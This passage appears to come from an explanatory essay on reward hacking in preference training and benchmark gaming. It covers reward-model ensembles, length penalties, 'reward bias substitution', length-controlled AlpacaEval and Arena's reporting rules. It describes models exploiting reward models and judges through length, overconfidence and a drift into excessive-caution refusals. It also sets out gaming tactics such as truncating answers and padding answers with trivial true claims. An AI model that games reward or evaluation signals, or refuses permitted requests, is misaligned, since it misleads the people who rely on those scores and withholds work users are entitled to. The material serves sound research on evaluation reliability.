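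Selecting the highest-scoring methods could produce the same literature even if no researcher hid a result or set out to exploit the judge. Suppose 20 teams each try a new training method. Each method changes the judge's score partly through real improvement and partly through features that affect the score without improving the answers. These two effects vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of the 20 methods will show a gain of about 8 points, of which only about 4 will be real. If that team gets the publication and the others copy its method, the next generation of methods will start from one that was chosen partly for features that only raise the score.

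Re-testing could correct the record, but it offers less reward and can be expensive. Rosset and colleagues spent about $40,000 per round on sampling and labelling, or about $240,000 over six rounds. Tsai and colleagues used a tenth of the prompts, about 126,000 calls to GPT-4o and two days on four graphics processors. Their paper appeared 31 months after the original. By then, GPT-4o was no longer a leading judge and both models they had trained were out of date.

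## Trials of remedies: length correction, penalties and mixed scores

Re-tests like the one of DNO usually come too late to help people choose a model. Other remedies act sooner, by changing how developers train models, how they calculate scores or what they publish. Most of the ones researchers have tried reduce the fault they were designed for, but few trials checked what else changed.

### Staying close to the starting model

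The KL penalty discourages all movement away from the starting model, whether or not the reward model scores the new answers correctly. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that the penalty therefore doesn't correct the reward model's errors, and that developers want the trained model to move when the reward model's scores are correct.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated Gao's experiment with a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters and proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion. In some runs they deliberately mislabelled 25% of the comparisons, because human annotators disagree about that often. With a single proxy and these noisy labels, a penalty weight of 0.2 eliminated over-optimisation but left the chat model with a significantly lower gold score than it could have reached.

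Stopping training early costs less, and Gao and colleagues found that it worked just as well, but it is hard to know when to stop. In an experiment, the gold score shows where the peak is. To find it in practice, a developer would have to keep paying people to compare new answers with old ones.

### Several reward models instead of one

A more direct approach is to train several reward models and distrust any answer on which they disagree. Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining the scores of such an *ensemble*:

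mean score = average of the members' scores

worst-case score = lowest of the members' scores

uncertainty-weighted score = average − λ × variance of the scores

Suppose five reward models score a bad answer 2.0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.0 and 0.2, and all score a decent answer 0.4. The bad answer has the higher mean, 0.5 against 0.4, because one model badly overrates it. Its worst-case score is 0, and its uncertainty-weighted score is 0.22 with λ at 0.5, the value that worked best in the best-of-n trials. The decent answer scores 0.4 by both of these methods, so both choose it.

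In the trials, the chat model wrote up to 12,500 answers to each prompt. An ensemble of five reward models raised the final gold score above the single-model average by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The worst-case and uncertainty-weighted methods showed no over-optimisation, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted methods reduced over-optimisation but needed a small KL penalty to prevent it. A penalty weight of 0.01 was enough, a twentieth of what a single reward model required, and it did not noticeably reduce performance.

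The percentages slightly overstate the benefit of ensembles because they compare scores at the end of the run, when over-optimisation was already lowering the single models' results. A developer who stopped when the score peaked would gain less from an ensemble. But developers rarely know where the peak is, which is a good reason to use an ensemble.

An ensemble helps only where its members make different mistakes. The five reward models in Coste's ensembles started from the same language model and were trained on the same data. Only the order of the data and the initial values of the final scoring layer differed. To get more variety, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, then made five reward models from each. The 25 reward models of a given size were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. But in the summarising and chat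 tasks, when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 answers, they gave their highest scores to different answers more than half the time. Ensembles that combined models from different pretraining runs worked better than ensembles from a single run, and both worked better than one reward model.

Some faults persisted with every ensemble. Models trained to write factually consistent summaries made them too short, models trained on general summary quality made them too long, and chat assistants overused stock formats. All the reward models for a task were trained on the same labels, so they shared any bias in those labels and did not disagree about it. Coste's experiment could not reveal this kind of failure, because a gold model supplied the labels.

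The Bradley–Terry formula fits only differences between scores, so one reward model may score every answer to a prompt three points higher than another does. Taking the lowest score would then always mean using the same model. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a small penalty during training that pulls the scores of the two answers in each pair towards a sum of zero.

Pretraining five language models is too expensive for most developers. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that a single reward model with three scoring layers reached gold scores similar to those of three separate models. The three layers share almost all of the model's other weights, so they probably share most of their errors too. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles whose members each had their own small set of extra weights resisted reward hacking better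 than ensembles of scoring layers.

### Making length expensive

Developers who know that a reward model overrates length can correct for it directly. They can subtract a penalty from the reward for each word, or balance the preference data so that the longer answer wins no more often than the shorter one. They can also train a reward model with two outputs, one that captures the effect of length and one meant to measure everything else, and use only the second.

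*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) summarises Bu and colleagues' 2025 test of the last two methods. Both methods made scores depend less on length but predicted people's preferences less accurately. On prompts where annotators wanted the longer answer, the failure rate more than doubled. The methods treat length as pure bias, but some long answers are better because they contain more, so these failures were predictable. The study that introduced the two-output design had reported little loss of accuracy, and its chat models improved when compared at equal length. The results may differ because the two tests differed in how many prompts called for a long answer.

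Length penalties in DPO also solve only part of the problem. Park and colleagues (2024) added one and got shorter answers, but length still explained 19% to 37% of the variation in what the trained models had learned to favour in 11 of 12 settings. Miao and colleagues (2025) re-tested a length penalty in RLHF and found that GPT-4's preference for the trained model still declined late in training. The model had begun to refuse requests out of excessive caution, which the length penalty did not discourage.

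### Shorter answers and more mistakes

Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*: a developer suppresses one bias, and training exploits another instead. To demonstrate it, they trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small chat model, with reinforcement learning on this reward:

reward = reward-model score − λ × number of tokens / 100

They ran the training four times at each of three values of λ. At λ = 8, cutting 34 tokens from an answer is worth 2.7 points. They tested the models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and open factual questions from TriviaQA. For each TriviaQA question, the model also stated how likely its answer was to be right.

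| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU, correct | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA, correct | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a correct answer carries more confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

The penalty shortened the answers, as intended, without lowering MMLU scores. But at λ = 8 the model answered far fewer open questions correctly while stating slightly higher confidence. Training without a penalty did not change accuracy or confidence, so the penalty caused the damage. The size of the damage is uncertain, since the 95% interval for the 41% figure runs from 29% to 52%. At λ = 4 the changes in accuracy and confidence could be due to chance.

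The model became more overconfident mainly because its accuracy fell. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 24 points without the penalty and by 43 points at λ = 8. Lower accuracy accounts for 15 points of that 19-point increase, and higher confidence accounts for the other four.

Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, and that reward models score confident answers more highly. Other studies support both parts of this explanation, but the experiment did not test whether confidence had increased the model's reward. The researchers also did not count refusals, which would lower accuracy on open questions even if the model had lost no knowledge, although they think refusals are an unlikely cause. The experiment shows that a length penalty can do hidden harm. It is weaker evidence that a shift towards confidence caused the harm, and it covers only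 one chat model, one reward model and one set of training prompts. A standard test of sycophancy found no significant change.

### Why a fixed set of answers cannot identify a cure

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. If its scores no longer follow length and it still picks the better answers, they conclude that the correction worked. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test of this kind can show whether the correction removed the bias or only shifted it, even if the developers know the true quality of every answer.

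The proof uses answers with three features, here called length, confidence and quality. Users care only about quality. The reward model adds up all three, and the correction removes length, leaving confidence plus quality. The three features are unrelated in the fixed test set, so the correction looks perfect there.

In the chat model that the developer goes on to train, the features may be related. If its longer answers tend to be more hedged, for example, removing the reward for length will produce shorter and more confident answers. When the features follow normal distributions and training uses a KL penalty of weight β, the correction changes the average of any other feature by

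change = −(covariance of that feature with length) / β

The table applies this to four starting models with β at 1. Each feature has a standard deviation of 1, so covariances equal correlations.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Cure |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Better answers with a new bias |
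| −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Shifted bias |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

All four rows use the same reward model, correction and test answers, so any score computed from these is the same in every row, even though the outcomes range from a cure to a loss of quality. Adding test questions or checking the same answers for more kinds of bias does not help, because neither provides the missing information about the starting model.

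In the published proof, the correlations in the middle two rows are +0.5 instead of −0.5, so confidence falls along with length. Lamparth and colleagues count this as redirection because they include any change in a second bias, even a reduction. The table reverses the sign so that confidence rises as length falls, which is what shifting a bias usually means. The proof works with either sign.

Fixed tests can still be informative, although the theorem rules out certainty. Wen and colleagues (2025), whose results Lamparth and colleagues summarise, trained ten reward models on labels with varying amounts of noise. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard fixed test, had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the reward models' performance in best-of-n sampling and 0.61 with their performance in reinforcement learning. The proof also assumes that the test answers don't come from the starting model. If they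 do, a developer who knows β can reweight them to predict the result of training, though not reliably when training favours answers that the starting model almost never gives.

### Thirty published corrections and a better test

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training, and none reported enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without shifting it or overcorrecting. The reviewers judged that true quality fell in at least one setting in five of the works. Another 12 showed that the trained model had improved, but did not report what happened to a stated list of other biases. The remaining 13 did not measure the effect on the trained model's true quality. The finding is about missing evidence, so some or even most of the corrections may have worked.

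For two of the five, the evidence of harm comes from Lamparth and colleagues' own re-tests. One of these corrections (Huang et al., 2025) fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it. Across five reward models, this cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. That correlation was calculated across answers to different prompts, but best-of-n sampling chooses among answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the average strength of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116.

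This can happen when some prompts attract both longer answers and higher scores. Suppose essays average 500 words and score 2, while short factual answers average 50 words and score 0. The curve attributes the two-point difference to length. The correction then lowers the score of a 600-word essay relative to a 400-word one, even if the reward model never favoured longer essays.

The re-test used each corrected reward model to choose among 64 answers. In comparisons adjusted for length, its choices beat those of the uncorrected version between 48.2% and 51.2% of the time, so the correction made little difference. The largest loss was in mathematics, where the share of correct choices fell from 71.5% to 67.9% for one reward model. The other correction, which removes a direction associated with length from the reward model's internal activity, won more than half of the comparisons for four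 of the five reward models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues developed that method themselves, so a re-test by another group would be more convincing.

They propose testing the corrected reward model by using it for its actual purpose. A developer would run best-of-n sampling or a short period of reinforcement learning on at least two starting models from different families, and compare the results with and without the correction. The developer should report correctness and, at a minimum, changes in length, confidence and sycophancy. The developer should also report how much the correction changed the spread of the scores, because halving every score leaves the ranking of answers unchanged but has the same effect on training as doubling the KL penalty. If quality falls, the developer should try weaker versions of the correction to see whether it was merely too strong.

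This test is sensible and practical, at least with best-of-n sampling. As Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge, it can show only that training did not exploit the biases on the list. It also requires a trustworthy measure of quality, which developers lack for open-ended requests. Their own demonstration doesn't meet the standard they set because it uses a single starting model.

### Correcting a judge's verdicts for length

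A correction can also act on the score after training is finished. AlpacaEval's original win rate was easy to raise with longer answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They fitted the judge's verdicts with the formula

P(model preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(m + φ × tanh(d/s) + q))

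Here *m* measures how good the model is relative to the baseline, *d* is the difference in length, *s* is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ measures how strongly the judge responds to length. The term *q* allows for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. The tanh function levels off, so an answer that is already much longer gains little from extra length. Setting *d* to zero and averaging over the 805 instructions gives the corrected win rate.

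Suppose *m* is 0.2, φ is 0.8, *q* is zero and the model's answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The formula predicts a win rate of 69%. Without the length term it predicts 55%, so most of the apparent lead comes from length. The method resembles Arena's style control but fits a separate length coefficient for each model.

To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues told models to be either concise or as detailed as possible. The uncorrected win rate of GPT-4 Turbo, measured against its own ordinary answers, ranged from 22.9% when concise to 64.3% when detailed. After correction, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the increase was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

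Arena's own ranking did not yet adjust for length, so the higher correlation suggests that the judge had overvalued length even more than the voters did. The correlation does not show that the corrected score measures usefulness.

The length correction undermined some earlier claims. It raised the win rate of the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote short answers, from 15.8% to 30.2%, and moved it up 20 places. "Self-Rewarding Language Models" had claimed that its model outperformed this version, with a win rate of 20.4%. That model would have needed to gain almost ten points to stay ahead, but its answers were longer than the baseline's, and the correction tends to lower the scores of such models.

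Dubois and colleagues also anticipated that a developer could cheat by cutting off the model's answers to questions it handles badly. The regression would then attribute the losses to the answers' short length and restore the lost points. To prevent this, they added a weak penalty on φ so that the regression would attribute such losses to the model first.

Length still has some effect on the corrected score. Lamparth and colleagues cite a case in which one model's corrected win rate ranged from 23% to 29% depending only on how long it was told to make its answers. Some of that difference may be deserved, since a very short answer can leave out something useful. More importantly, the formula corrects only for length. In Tsai and colleagues' re-test, DNO raised Llama 3.1 8B above the original Llama 3.1 70B on the corrected score. That gain may have come partly from judge biases other than length.

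### Mixing votes with fact-checking

Arena's factuality score measures errors directly instead of adjusting for a feature, such as length, that may hide them.

Scoring factuality as well as votes makes some tricks harder. Bold headings don't improve the factuality result, and a confident invention that wins votes will lose points if the search agents detect it. But a developer could still raise the score without making answers more useful. The factuality result depends on the average probability that an answer's claims are true, so adding obvious facts reduces the effect of an error. An answer with four true claims and one false one averages about 80%. Adding five trivial true claims raises that to 90% and makes the answer longer, which voters tend to like. Such padding could therefore improve both halves of the score. Counting serious errors per answer, or ignoring claims that don't help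 to answer the question, would make it less effective.

A model could also learn to be vague, since an answer without checkable claims can't lose on factuality. The votes are meant to discourage empty answers, but they may not discourage fluent ones that avoid specifics. Neither answer contained a checkable claim in 24% of the text comparisons that Arena sampled, so the votes alone decided those.

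Arena chooses the weight given to factuality, and no formula can determine the right one. Someone checking a drug interaction would want factuality to count for much more than the default 25%, and someone writing a limerick would want it to count for much less. At the default, votes count three times as much as factuality, so one point gained with voters makes up for roughly three points lost on facts. Arena sells services to the companies it ranks, and some of them do better under a lower weight, so it helps that Arena also plotted the models' scores across the full range of weights.

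Arena's newer ranking of AI agents shows how easily a replacement for votes can go wrong. Launched in June 2026, it uses signals from real sessions, including one called Steerability, which measured whether a model fixed a mistake after a correction from the user. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, a model that made more mistakes had more chances to pass, while one that got things right the first time earned no credit. Arena redefined the signal on 30 September. Twelve days later it changed another signal, which measured recovery from failed commands and also gave no credit for avoiding them. Arena found both faults and explained them publicly.

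### Reporting rules

The remaining remedies change what readers learn about the score without changing the score itself. In 2025, Singh and colleagues proposed several such rules in their audit of Arena, and Arena has adopted some.

| Rule | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the scores of all privately tested versions | Not adopted; companies receive the results privately |
| Set a public limit on versions per company | Not adopted; limited only by Arena's capacity |
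| Mark scores based on votes from before release | Adopted in September 2025 |
| List retired models publicly | Adopted in June 2025 |
| Require early-access models to match the released version | In force by April 2026 |

Arena now labels any model that a company tested anonymously "preliminary" after release until it has enough fresh votes. This label is broader than the one Arena first promised, which depended on how many models the company had tested. However, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* doesn't specify how many votes are enough. Early votes also still count towards the score. Arena could discard them, and in July 2026 it limited one Claude model's scores on four rankings to votes from 1 July onwards, without giving a reason.

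The matching rule addresses the Llama 4 problem more directly. To have an early-access model ranked, a company must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model, and Arena removes the score if the two differ. The April 2026 version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still let a company choose a system prompt when Arena evaluated its public model, which could have made the model behave differently on Arena than elsewhere. The October version no longer includes that permission.

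Since July 2025, Arena has limited how many votes count from the most frequently repeated prompts, which filters out about 10% of votes and reduces the incentive to train on those prompts. In September 2025, it began removing votes from users with statistically abnormal patterns. Arena also now shows the range of ranks each model could plausibly hold, but it still gives every model a unique rank, so a company whose model is statistically tied for first can advertise first place.

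Neither the policy nor the changelog includes evidence on whether these rules have made published scores more accurate. Arena could estimate this from data it already has by comparing each model's preliminary score with its score from fresh votes alone. If private testing inflates scores through luck, the fresh-vote scores should be lower on average. The comparison would not detect a model tuned to voters' tastes, because the new voters would probably share those tastes.

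Some owners of benchmarks outside Arena keep their test questions private. This makes it harder for models to learn the answers in training, but a company can still submit many versions and report the best. If 27 equally good models each got about half the questions right on a private test of 500, and their errors were independent, the top score would be about 4.5 points too high. The owner therefore also has to limit submissions or publish them all.

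A company could also name its benchmarks before running them. A model no better than its rival will very probably win at least four of 12 evenly matched tests, but it has only a 6% chance of winning all of four tests named in advance. Naming the tests does little good if the company has already run them in private. The results would be more credible if someone else chose the tests after the model's release and ran them on the version that customers use.
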